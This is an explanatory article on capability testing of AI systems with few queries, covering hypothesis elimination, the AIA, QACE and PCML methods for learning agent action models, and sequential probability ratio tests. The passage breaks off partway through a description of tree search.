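# Active Hypothesis Elimination for Testing AI Capabilities with Few Queries

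## Capability testing as a search among hypotheses

Capability testing means giving an AI system questions, tasks or instructions and recording the results to find out what it can do. Most testers use a benchmark, a standard collection of tasks that every system attempts in full. In active hypothesis elimination, the tester instead starts with a set of candidate descriptions of the system and runs a test for which they predict different results. The tester discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result, then repeats the step until the remaining candidates all imply the same answer to the tester's question. A closely related method, Bayesian experimental design, gives each candidate a probability and updates it after every result. Another, adaptive ability testing, was developed for testing people. It places the test-taker on a scale of ability and picks each question to suit the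 current estimate.

The main reason to use few tests is that testing a large model takes a lot of computing time. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the HELM benchmark, evaluated 30 language models. One of them, the open 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, received 849,303 queries. Answering them took 4,200 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, or 175 days on a single GPU. The figure is dated because hardware and models have changed, but *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) still cites it to explain why so many researchers are trying to shrink benchmarks.

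Agents have made each test task more expensive. An agent is a system that works through a task over many steps, for instance by browsing websites or running commands. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications, cost $386 in model fees for one run of Claude Opus 5.5 inside the agent software Claude Code (about $1.29 per task), and $166 for one run of GPT 6.1 Sol inside Codex (about $0.55 per task). The most expensive commercial model in the HELM study cost less than two cents per query, so one agent task now costs roughly 30 to 70 times as much. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the length of the runs, because every step needs at least one call to the model and a single task can take dozens of steps. Development teams also pay again each time they change the prompt, the model or the surrounding software, and two dozen runs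 at $386 would cost more than $9,000.

### The basic terms

A query is one interaction with the system under test. It consists of a question, a task or a sequence of instructions, together with the result the tester records. An item is a query that comes from a prepared bank and has a fixed scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice question with an answer key.

A hypothesis is a description of how the system would respond to every possible query. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the tester is willing to consider at the start. The version space is the subset of these that agree with every response so far. A discriminating query is one for which at least two hypotheses in the version space predict different responses. If all the hypotheses in the version space predict the same response, the query cannot help the tester choose between them, although any other response would show that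 none of them is right.

A fixed test suite is a set of items that the tester chooses in advance and gives unchanged to every system. In adaptive testing, the tester chooses each query based on the responses so far. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines an "evaluation protocol" that covers both. It consists of a rule for selecting queries and an estimator, which is a procedure for drawing a conclusion from the queries and responses. The paper treats a capability as a summary of how the system behaves across a whole family of tasks, which is usually much larger than any test. For addition, the family contains every pair of whole numbers. The estimator therefore has to infer the unobserved results, which requires an assumption about how they relate to the observed ones.

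### Fifteen tasks and a ladder

A small example shows how much such an assumption contributes. Suppose a suite has 15 tasks, and the system either passes or fails each one and would get the same result if it tried again. The tester wants to know the full pattern of passes and failures, so each hypothesis is one possible pattern.

If the tester assumes no structure among the 15 tasks, any combination of passes and failures is possible, so the hypothesis class contains 2^15 = 32,768 patterns. Each task the tester runs halves the version space, to 16,384, then 8,192, and so on. After 14 tasks, two patterns remain that differ only on the task not yet run, so the tester has to run all 15, whatever the order.

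Now suppose that the tasks form a strict order of difficulty, so that a system that passes one task also passes every easier task. The whole pattern then depends only on the hardest task the system passes, which can be anything from 0 (it passes none) to 15, so only 16 patterns remain in the hypothesis class. The tester can begin with task 8, where half the hypotheses predict a pass and half a failure, and keep halving the hypotheses that remain. For a system that passes tasks 1 to 10, the test runs as follows.

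| Task run | Result | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | pass | 8 to 15 |
| 12 | fail | 8 to 11 |
| 10 | pass | 10 and 11 |
| 11 | fail | 10 |

The procedure identifies the pattern in four queries, as it would for any of the 16 levels. Three queries would not be enough, because three pass/fail results have only eight possible combinations. General bounds on the number of queries extend this counting argument. Running task 3 after the first result would have wasted a query, since every remaining hypothesis predicted a pass on it.

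Choosing the tasks one at a time matters here. A tester who chose tasks 3, 6, 9 and 12 in advance would be left with three or four possible levels. To be sure of the exact level with a fixed list, the tester would need all 15 tasks, even on the ladder, because each level differs from the next on only one task. Levels 7 and 8, for example, differ only on task 8.

But adaptive choice alone does not reduce the number of queries. If all 32,768 patterns are possible, even an adaptive tester needs 15 queries. Each query halves the version space with or without the ladder assumption, but the assumption makes the starting version space 2,048 times smaller. Without it, the four results in the table would leave eleven tasks open and 2,048 patterns consistent with the evidence. The ladder assumption rules out all but one of them.

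A wrong assumption therefore gives a wrong answer, possibly without any warning. For example, a system might pass every task except task 8, perhaps because that task needs a file format the system's software cannot open. The failure on task 8 leaves levels 0 to 7. The system then passes tasks 4, 6 and 7, so the tester concludes that it is at level 7 and passes 7 of the 15 tasks, when it really passes 14. The same procedure can also overestimate a system, giving a perfect score to one that passes only tasks 8, 12, 14 and 15. In both cases, every response is consistent with the final hypothesis.

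The tester can guard against this by also running some non-discriminating queries. In the first case, checking any one of tasks 9 to 15 would have produced a pass, which is inconsistent with every hypothesis in the version space. The version space would then be empty, and the tester would know that the true pattern was never in the hypothesis class. These checks reduce the number of queries saved, and a few of them can easily miss a rarer exception.

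On the available evidence, real agent tasks are not very close to a ladder. In *WebArena-Pro*, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 187 of 300 tasks (62.3%). On a strict ladder, two systems with equal scores would pass exactly the same tasks. But Codex solved 36 of the 44 communication tasks and Claude Code 32, while Claude Code solved 36 of the 63 business-operations tasks and Codex 31. The totals for the six subject areas imply that the two agents got different results on at least 12 tasks. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because agents do not behave identically from run to run.

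Data on a larger number of agents support the same conclusion. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measured the correlation between success on one task and success on another, across all the agents that had attempted both. The average correlation was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. At 0.03, knowing that an agent passed one task barely helps predict whether it will pass another. Most of the paper's benchmarks record a single attempt per task, which adds noise and probably lowers the correlations somewhat. Even so, treating such a suite as a strict ladder would be a serious mistake. Practical ability tests use item response theory, a family of statistical models that make the weaker assumption that a more difficult item lowers the chance of success without ruling it out.

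### What the tester wants to know

On a perfect ladder, a tester only needs to know a system's level. A system at level 10 scores 10 out of 15, ranks above a system at level 9, and can do exactly the tasks up to level 10. When the ladder assumption fails, estimating a system's score, ranking it against others, and identifying which tasks it can do become separate goals, and a method that serves one may be of little use for another.

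The most modest goal is to estimate a model's score on a given suite. Zhang and colleagues define the problem as estimating a new model's average score on a large benchmark when the tester can run it on only a few of the items. The target is well defined, and anyone can check the estimate by running the full benchmark, but the estimate does not extend to tasks outside the suite.

A more ambitious goal is to place a system on an ability scale. The tester wants a number that can be compared across systems, even if they attempted different items, and that predicts how likely a system is to pass an item of known difficulty. This requires information about the items, usually from the responses of systems that others have already tested. Sometimes the tester needs only the order of the systems. Ndzomga treats this as a separate aim from predicting scores. The distinction is justified because a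 small set of tasks that overstates every agent's score by ten percentage points gives inaccurate scores but still ranks the agents correctly. In Ndzomga's view, most practical decisions, such as which model to use or where to place an agent on a leaderboard, depend only on the ranking.

The third goal is to describe what the system can do and under which conditions. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to deliver groceries but is not sure it can do the job. The person might want to know whether the robot would carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag in summer. An average score would not answer that question. Their method instead produces statements of the form "if these conditions hold and the agent carries out these actions, these effects will follow."

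Finding the right description of this kind is hard because there are so many candidates. In the simple planning language that Verma and colleagues use, an action may require a given fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, and may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. The language allows seven of these nine combinations and excludes two as redundant, such as requiring a fact to be true and then making it true. With seven combinations per fact for each action, an agent with just two actions and five relevant facts has 7^10, or about 282 million, possible descriptions. Testing them one by one is impractical, so a tester with this goal has the most to gain from queries that eliminate many hypotheses at once.

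Scores also depend on test conditions, which a single number tends to hide. On the 79 audio and video tasks in *WebArena-Pro*, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 57.0% of the time when it had tools for transcribing sound and extracting video frames, and 26.6% of the time without them. Both figures are correct, but neither alone defines the model's ability on those tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the best systems appear to be improving. A hypothesis that omits such limits does not fully describe how the system would respond.

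### Four positions on how to choose tests

Researchers disagree about the best way to choose queries, partly because they are after different goals.

Verma and colleagues favor elimination, in which the tester looks for queries on which rival models of the agent predict different outcomes and rules out whole groups of models after each response. Proponents of Bayesian experimental design, which dates back to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in the 1950s, prefer to keep a probability for every hypothesis and choose the query with the greatest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the query is predicted to reduce uncertainty. Since the 1970s, psychometricians, who measure human abilities, have built adaptive tests that select the next item to improve the current estimate of the test-taker's ability as much as possible. The builders of fixed suites such as HELM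 want to test every model on the same items under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues support plain random sampling with their finding that earlier, more elaborate methods do not consistently beat a simple sample average when a new model is better than previous models.

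## The case for eliminating rival models of an agent

Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and their colleagues developed their elimination method for people who have to decide whether to rely on a system they did not build. Srivastava and Verma explain in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2025) that conventional software verification relies mainly on the designer, who supplies the program, assumptions about its environment and a property to check, for example that a car's speed is zero when it reaches its final position. This works badly for a system that takes new tasks from its users and changes as it learns, because the designer cannot foresee the tasks and users cannot inspect the program. Srivastava and Verma conclude that users need their own assessments, specific to their deployment and repeated as the system changes.

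Source code and network weights are of little use to a non-expert, so the result should be in the user's own vocabulary, with facts such as "the package is in the truck." The method also should not rely on the user to think of the right tests. According to *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), most non-experts hesitate to ask questions about new AI tools and often do not know which questions would reveal the tools' limits. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, argue that an assessment should require very little of the AI system, so that it does not hold back developers. In AIhub's *Interview with Pulkit Verma* (2024), Verma describes third-party assessment of this kind as a possible solution for non-experts.

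Verma and colleagues introduced their first full method, the Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA), in the paper with the grocery robot. AIA applies the elimination strategy to short sequences of instructions that the agent runs in a simulator.

### Describing an agent by its actions

Each hypothesis in AIA is an action model, written in a style that goes back to STRIPS, a 1971 planning system. The model lists the agent's actions and gives each one preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. Preconditions and effects consist of predicates, statements about particular objects that are either true or false. Verma and colleagues' example is a delivery agent with an action `load_truck`. Its preconditions are that the truck and the package are both at a given location. Its effects are that the package is in the truck and no longer at that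 location. The tester knows the action's name but has to discover its preconditions and effects.

The tester must fill two slots for each pair of a predicate and an action, one for the precondition and one for the effect. Each slot is positive (the predicate must be true, or becomes true), negative (it must be false, or becomes false) or absent. Three predicates matter for `load_truck`: truck at the location, package at the location, and package in the truck. Each predicate allows the seven combinations counted earlier, so this one action has 7^3 = 343 possible models.

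An agent that simply acts in a simulator may have no list of its actions' preconditions and effects, so AIA does not rely on asking the agent for them directly. It uses plan-outcome queries, each consisting of a starting state and a plan (a sequence of actions). The agent executes the plan in the simulator until it finishes or reaches a step it cannot carry out. The response records how many steps the agent completed and the state at that point.

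Suppose the truck and the package start at the same location and the plan is to load the package twice. The delivery agent completes one step and ends with the package inside the truck and the truck still at the location. The second load fails because the first removed the package from the location. An action model without this effect would predict two successful loads.

### Three queries for one action

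With only 343 models, a tester can compare each response with every model. Each of the three queries in the table consists of a single load at a depot, with the package starting outside the truck.

| Starting state | Result | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Truck and package both at the depot | Success: the package is in the truck and no longer at the depot | 12 |
| Truck elsewhere, package at the depot | Failure | 4 |
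| Truck at the depot, package elsewhere | Failure | 2 |

The successful load rules out most of the models because the response describes the whole final state. The truck was at the depot before and after, which fits three of the seven combinations for that predicate. The package was at the depot before the load but not after, which fits two combinations, and it was in the truck only after the load, which also fits two. That leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 models. The two failures then show that the truck and the package must both be at the depot for a load to succeed.

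The last two models differ on whether loading requires the package not to be in the truck already. To separate them, the tester would need a package that is at the depot and in the truck at the same time. The agent can never produce that state, because the package is no longer at the depot once it is loaded. The two models therefore predict the same result for every query the tester can run, and Verma and colleagues call such models functionally equivalent. A user can predict the agent's behavior with either one.

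### Eliminating models without listing them

Listing the models soon becomes impossible as actions and predicates are added. AIA avoids the list by working with abstract models, which leave some slots undecided. It proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from an empty model, with every slot undecided, and selects one slot, such as "truck at the location" as a precondition of `load_truck`.
2. It makes three versions of the model, one for each mode of that slot.
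3. It takes the versions two at a time and constructs a query for which they predict different outcomes.
4. It runs the query on the agent and rejects any version whose prediction does not fit the response.
5. It moves on to another slot with the surviving version or versions, and stops when no slot is undecided.

The possible abstract models form a lattice, with the empty model at the top and one more slot filled at each level below. Each abstract model has three refinements on the next level and nine on the level after that, and rejecting the model removes all its refinements. In a problem with 20 slots, rejecting one way to fill the first slot eliminates 3^19, or about 1.2 billion, of the 3.5 billion ways to fill all the slots (counting the redundant combinations). Verma and colleagues prove that this never removes a correct model, since every refinement of a rejected model contains the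 same wrong mode. The algorithm only has to store its current position in the lattice.

AIA constructs the query using an ordinary planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It first merges the two versions into one combined model with two copies of every predicate, one for each version. An action is available in the combined model if at least one version allows it. If both allow it, each copy changes as its own version predicts. The planner reaches its goal when some predicate has different values in the two copies, or when an action is possible in only one version. The resulting plan and its starting state form a discriminating query. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when such a query exists. The plans in their experiments had at most three actions. They did not rank queries by expected information because every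 possible plan is a potential query, which makes the usual calculations infeasible.

A complication arises when the agent cannot execute the query. Suppose two abstract models both require the truck to be at the location, and neither has a decision yet on where the package must be. In one, loading puts the package in the truck; in the other, it has no effect. The planner proposes to place the truck at the location and load, but nothing in the query puts the package there, so the load fails. This failure cannot count against either model, because a precondition that is still undecided may have caused it. (In the table above, failures did eliminate models, but those models were complete.)

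AIA then searches its stored states for one in which the agent can execute the failed action and which contains everything true at the point of failure, plus some further facts. Any predicate that is false in that state cannot be a positive precondition. AIA tests the further facts one at a time to find the remaining preconditions. For the delivery agent, it would find a state with the package next to the truck, where loading succeeds. Even a failed query therefore fills at least one slot, so the algorithm always finishes.

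### How many queries it took

Verma and colleagues tested AIA on ten standard problems from the International Planning Competition. In each, the agent followed an action model hidden from AIA. The table gives the results for four of the problems: moving balls with a robot (Gripper), stacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages (Logistics) and a solitaire card game (Freecell). The number of slots is 2 × predicates × actions, counting a predicate once for each way it can be applied to an action's objects.

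| Problem | Predicates | Actions | Slots | Queries | Queries per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 0.31 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 0.27 |

These ratios probably make AIA look more efficient than it is. Not every predicate can apply to every action, and Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, count only the combinations that fit. This gives 20 slots for Gripper instead of 30, and 52 for Blocksworld instead of 72. With their slot counts, the original query counts give 0.8 to 1.1 queries per slot on the six problems both papers cover. They also write that AIA "queries exhaustively" for all the slots.

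So AIA needs roughly one query per slot, still far fewer than testing models one by one would take. Gripper's 20 slots form ten predicate-action pairs, which gives 7^10, or about 282 million, possible models, and AIA found the right one in 17 queries. With yes/no responses, even queries that each eliminated half the remaining models would have taken 29. AIA can use fewer because each response describes an entire state. Adding a predicate to one action multiplies the number of models by seven but adds only about two queries.

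AIA also constructed queries quickly, averaging between 5 and 25 milliseconds per query on nine of the ten problems. On Freecell, it took 2.24 seconds per query, or about 20 minutes for all 535.

The results were less consistent when the agent reported its state as an image. Verma and colleagues wrote image classifiers to detect each predicate and tried AIA on two small simulated games, where it found the correct model both times. AIA used 201 queries for 210 slots in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but 252 queries for only 40 slots in Doors. They do not explain the Doors result, which conflicts with their statement that AIA never needs as many queries as there are slots.

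Verma and Srivastava also consider queries for which the agent reports the preconditions of the action that failed, which would require even fewer queries. Two per action would be enough, one in which the action fails and one in which it succeeds, for a total of six on Gripper and 20 on Freecell. But an agent that does not know its actions' preconditions would have to try the action in every possible state to produce such a response. Plan-outcome queries require the agent to execute only a few actions, though the tester needs more of them.

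### Choosing queries or watching the agent

A tester could instead learn the action model from records of what the agent happens to do. Verma and Srivastava object that a passive learner can mistake a coincidence for a requirement. If a delivery robot has only handled blue crates, its records are consistent with a rule that crates must be blue. The records can also omit a real requirement. If every recorded trip was within one city, they cannot show whether the robot can drive between cities. A tester who controls the starting state can settle both questions by giving the robot a crate of another color and asking it to drive to another city.

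Verma and colleagues compared AIA with FAMA, a passive learner that Diego Aineto and colleagues published in 2019. They gave FAMA randomly generated runs of three actions, the length of AIA's longest plans. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner than AIA. But its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more runs, so a tester would not have known when to stop. AIA took less time per query and converged on the correct model. FAMA also ran out of memory on Freecell and on Barman, a problem about mixing drinks. It could not learn the correct model for Termes, a construction problem, because Termes has negative preconditions and FAMA assumes that there are none.

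This comparison favors AIA, but it does not isolate the benefit of choosing queries. The two systems differ in how they learn and in the data they receive, and some of FAMA's failures come from its memory use and its assumption about preconditions. Giving FAMA the runs that AIA had selected, or giving AIA's elimination step random runs, would have separated the two factors. The crate example is a stronger argument for active testing because it applies to any passive learner. A learner that sees only runs with blue crates cannot find out what happens with a red one, however many runs it sees.

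### The guarantee and its conditions

Verma and colleagues prove that AIA always terminates and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's true model. Few testing methods offer a comparable guarantee. A correct action model predicts the result of any plan, including untried ones, while a benchmark score only measures performance on the benchmark's tasks.

The proof requires a deterministic agent, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent must not change during testing. The tester must be able to observe the full state, know the names of the agent's actions, and have a simulator that matches reality. The user's vocabulary must also be able to express the true model, with preconditions written as a list of facts, each required to be true or required to be false. A rule such as "the package is at the depot or on the loading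 dock" does not fit this form unless the vocabulary has a single predicate that covers both places.

Nayyar and colleagues use the example of a planetary rover to show what can go wrong when the user's vocabulary is too small. The rover collects a rock sample only if its battery is at least half full. If the vocabulary has no predicate for the battery, two states can look identical to the tester even though the rover can collect the sample in only one of them. The same query may then succeed one time and fail another. Repeating queries could expose the problem, but AIA's implementation saves queries by storing each response and reusing it when the same query comes up again, so it keeps the first result even if a second attempt would have contradicted it.

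The starting states can also limit which models AIA can eliminate. In the experiments, AIA drew starting states from at most 60 states that the agent had reached by random actions. If two models differ only in situations that no plan can reach from those states, AIA cannot tell them apart and keeps both.

The experiments show that AIA works under its assumptions and how many queries it then needs. They don't test those assumptions, and they provide little evidence about how AIA performs when the assumptions fail. All ten competition agents followed models written in the same kind of language as AIA's hypotheses, so its hypothesis class included the true model from the start. The two image-based games also had a known model of this kind, and Verma and colleagues checked the result against it.

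### Whether modern agents meet the conditions

An obvious objection is that few modern agents fit this description. Agents built on language models behave differently from run to run. Many of them write commands as free text, so the tester has no short list of actions to examine. Their success also depends on conditions that a user may not think to include, such as the limits on computation that the AI Security Institute studied. The agent must also stay the same, and Nayyar and colleagues concede that this requirement fails when an agent learns, adapts or is modified after deployment.

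Verma, Srivastava and their colleagues presented the original conditions as a first step, and they argue that some are less demanding than they look. Nayyar and colleagues argue that most AI systems already use simulators for design, testing and verification. Verma and colleagues add that a system has to specify its instructions anyway for anyone to use it. The system does not need to know the user's vocabulary or explain itself, and its internal workings can take any form. Srivastava and Verma suggest that people who work together often share a vocabulary already, that an organization can train its users in a standard set of terms, and that existing techniques can extract concepts from neural networks.

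The 2021 work on discovering capabilities also relaxes the requirement for a useful list of actions, since an agent's basic actions may be uninformative to a user. In a video game, the basic actions are keystrokes, but a user wants to know whether the agent can pick up the key, open the door or defeat the monster. The method tracks changes in the game's state, described in the user's vocabulary, proposes capabilities at that level, and then uses queries to work out their preconditions and effects. In a user study, people answered questions about the agent faster and more accurately with these descriptions than with descriptions of keystrokes, which is direct evidence that users benefit from a readable account.

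*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) extends elimination to agents whose actions have random outcomes, and Nayyar and colleagues' paper extends it to agents that change. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) responds most directly to the objection by applying the approach to black-box systems such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents.

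The reply is convincing about simulators, since any test environment that the tester can reset and inspect will serve as one. It is weaker on the other conditions, because the earlier extensions relax them separately. The 2023 method allows random outcomes but assumes that the agent stays the same, while Nayyar and colleagues allow the agent to change but assume that its actions have fixed results. A language-model agent that receives regular updates violates both assumptions. Both methods, like the one for discovering capabilities, also need the user to supply the predicates and a function that checks whether each one is true. For a shopping agent, someone has to decide in advance that facts such as "the order went through" and "the address is correct" matter, and write the code that checks them.

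## Eliminating hypotheses when agents behave randomly or change

AIA discards an action model as soon as one response contradicts it. This is safe only if the agent always responds to the same query in the same way. Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent completes a task 80% of the time. A single failure does not contradict it, because it predicts an average of one failure in five runs. If the hypothesis is true, a tester who discards it at the first failure has an 89% chance of discarding it within ten runs.

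When an agent behaves randomly, the tester has to repeat the query and compare likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed results. Dividing one hypothesis's likelihood by another's shows how strongly the results favor the first over the second. The tester eliminates the second hypothesis only once this ratio is large enough.

### How many repetitions are enough

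In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop repeating a trial, to make factory quality control cheaper. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's success rate is 50% or 80%, and will tolerate a 5% chance of error in each direction. A success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under the 80% hypothesis as under the 50% hypothesis, and a failure is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. After s successes and f failures, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6^s × 0.4^f. The tester accepts 80% when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, accepts 50% when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs the task again.

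If every run has the same result, the test ends after seven successes or four failures. A failure cancels almost two successes, so an agent that fails once early and then always succeeds needs ten runs instead of seven.

The test's average length follows from the logarithm of the ratio. If the true rate is 80%, each run adds an average of 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 to the logarithm. The test stops near +2.94 (the logarithm of 19) 95% of the time and near −2.94 the other 5%, so the average final value is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.193 gives about 14 runs. If the true rate is 50%, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.223 per run, and the test takes about 12 runs on average.

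A test of fixed size needs more runs than Wald's sequential test. The usual normal approximation gives ((1.645 × 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.4)/0.3)², or about 24 runs, where 1.645 is the cut-off for a 5% error, 0.5 and 0.4 are the standard deviations of a single run at the two success rates, and 0.3 is the difference between those rates. The approximations for both tests are slight underestimates because successes come in whole numbers. An exact count gives averages of about 16 and 14 runs for Wald's test under the two hypotheses, and 28 runs for the smallest fixed test that keeps both errors below 5%. By either calculation, the sequential test needs roughly 40 to 50% fewer runs on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates has a lower average under either hypothesis.

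The test saves fewer runs when neither hypothesis is right. At a true rate of about 66%, the ratio doesn't drift in either direction, and the test takes around 25 runs on average. Hypotheses that are close together also take far more runs to separate. By Wald's formula, telling a rate of 90% from one of 80% with the same error rates takes about 72 runs on average if 90% is true.

### How consistent current models are

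How many times a tester needs to repeat a query depends on how erratic the system is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each presenting the same task with different wording or layout. Each model attempted each question six times.

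The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 tries, four for each question in a family, they averaged 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

Part of this drop occurs because a model with even a small error rate has 16 chances to make a mistake. If every try by the top five had carried the same independent risk of error, their average would have fallen to about 60%, but it stayed at 86% because the errors cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost consistency, averaged over all the models, to questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half to questions it got right only some of the time. A single query would expose the first kind of error, but only repeated queries can expose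 the second. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made very few errors of the second kind. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%. For GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, the figures were 85.4% and 60.9%.

Variation within families is a bigger problem for elimination. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three produced 11 failures combined. A tester who describes all four as "the same task" would see what looks like randomness, but much of it is a reliable response to a detail the description leaves out. Wald's test assumes that every run has the same chance of success, so repeating one variant many times can give a confident answer about that variant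 that is wrong for the family.

These rates probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model in a panel had got wrong. They also did not test agents, whose runs can diverge more because each task takes many steps.

### Separating what can happen from how often

Action models with random outcomes pose a further problem because there are infinitely many of them, so a tester cannot go through every pair. For example, "picking up the can works 70% of the time" and "picking up the can works 71% of the time" are different hypotheses. QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), introduced in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, avoids this problem by first working out which outcomes are possible and then estimating their probabilities.

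The running example is a café robot with a capability called `pick-item`, which requires an empty arm, a charged battery, and the robot and the item in the same place. The robot then picks up the item 70% of the time and drains its battery 20% of the time, and nothing changes the other 10%. QACE fills in one slot at a time, as AIA does, but its queries are policies instead of fixed plans. A policy is a rule that gives an instruction for each situation the robot may face, for example "if the arm is empty, pick up an item; if it is holding one, go to the dishwasher." A fixed plan would stop working as soon as one step had an unexpected result. A planner designed for uncertain outcomes searches for a policy that leads to a state where two versions of the model make incompatible predictions. The robot then carries out the policy five times.

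Elimination is again safe at this stage, because observing an outcome that is impossible under a hypothesis refutes that hypothesis, however random the agent is. But an outcome that never appears in a few runs may still be possible. `pick-item` drains the battery one time in five, so there is a 33% chance that five runs will never drain it. QACE reduces this risk by pooling the results of all its queries, so a capability that appears in many policies gets many more than five runs. It then estimates each probability as the share of runs in which the outcome occurred. Verma, Karia and Srivastava prove that these estimates converge to the true probabilities as the number of repetitions grows without limit, provided that the vocabulary is adequate and the tester can tell the different effects apart.

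The tests of QACE used five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. The baseline was GLIB, a 2021 method that explores by giving the agent goals far from its starting state. GLIB was not compatible with the café robot's planning system, so the comparison covered only the other four agents. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB used to reach its best accuracy, and it finished sooner on three of the four agents. GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse robot, which has only two capabilities, one of them with a fixed outcome.

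The 4% figure is impressive, but it does not isolate the benefit of choosing queries well, because some of the advantage may come from QACE's representation, which matches the way most of these agents were built. GLIB represents what it learns as a different kind of rule, so Verma, Karia and Srivastava had to use an approximate measure of accuracy to compare it with QACE.

### Finding capabilities that nobody has listed

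QACE still needs a list of the agent's capabilities. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), which studied video-game agents, did not need this list, but it only covered agents with fixed outcomes. An agent's capabilities depend on how it plans, so a software update can change them while its keystrokes stay the same.

The method finds candidate capabilities by recording the agent as it carries out random tasks. The tester gives the agent waypoints, a series of game states to reach in order, and notes where it gets stuck. The tester uses waypoints because the agent may have no command such as "defeat the monster."

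The experiments covered four grid-based games: one modeled on *The Legend of Zelda*, and others about cooking pasta, pushing blocks out of the way and building a snowman. Larger grids required more queries. In almost all cases, agents that followed a fixed policy also required more queries than agents that searched for a route, because the waypoints often lay off the policy's path. When an agent fails to reach a state, it may be incapable of reaching it, or it may simply never choose to go there. A user who wants to predict the agent's behavior can ignore this difference, but it matters to a user who wants to know what the agent could do under other instructions.

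### Learning probabilistic models of language-model agents

Bramblett and colleagues developed Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML), which discovers an agent's capabilities and models their random outcomes, and applied it to agents built on language models. They define a capability by its intent, a fact that the agent tries to make true. The tester gives the agent the intent, lets it act by any means, and records the state before and after. PCML uses these records to learn a set of conditional rules. For a household robot told to clean a room, one rule might apply when the robot has the vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at the charger. Under that rule, the room ends up clean with a drained battery 50% of the time, clean with the robot at the charger 25% of the time, and not clean with a drained battery the other 25%.

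In AIA and QACE, a precondition cannot contain an "or" like the one in that rule. PCML allows any logical combination of facts, which greatly enlarges the hypothesis class. Ten facts distinguish 1,024 states, and in principle the agent might behave differently in each.

PCML handles this class by tracking only two models, which bound the version space. It first groups the states in which a capability has produced the same set of outcomes. The pessimistic model applies each group's rule only to states the tester has tried. The optimistic model applies it to every state except those already in another group.

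Suppose the robot has sometimes cleaned the room when it was charged and had the vacuum cleaner, and has done nothing when it lacked the vacuum cleaner. Nobody has tested it at the charger with the vacuum cleaner and a flat battery. The pessimistic model has no rule for that state, while the optimistic model allows the robot to behave as it did in either of the other two. Telling the robot to clean from that state is therefore a discriminating query. If the outcomes match those of the charged robot, the tester groups the two states together and eliminates every model that separates them. PCML rebuilds both models from all the data after each query, so a rare outcome that turns up late can move a state to a different group. This means PCML can reverse an elimination, which AIA cannot do.

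### Using tree search to create test tasks

The most informative states may be many steps away, and the agent's own randomness makes it hard to steer there. PCML plans the route with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. It works as follows:

1. The search starts from one state and considers which capability to invoke first, which to invoke next, and so on, up to 20 in a row.
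2. At each step it calculates the probabilities of the resulting states under the pessimistic model and under the optimistic one.
3. It scores the step by the total variation distance between the two predictions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If one model gives a clean room a probability of 90% and the other 40%, with no other disagreement, the distance is 0.5.
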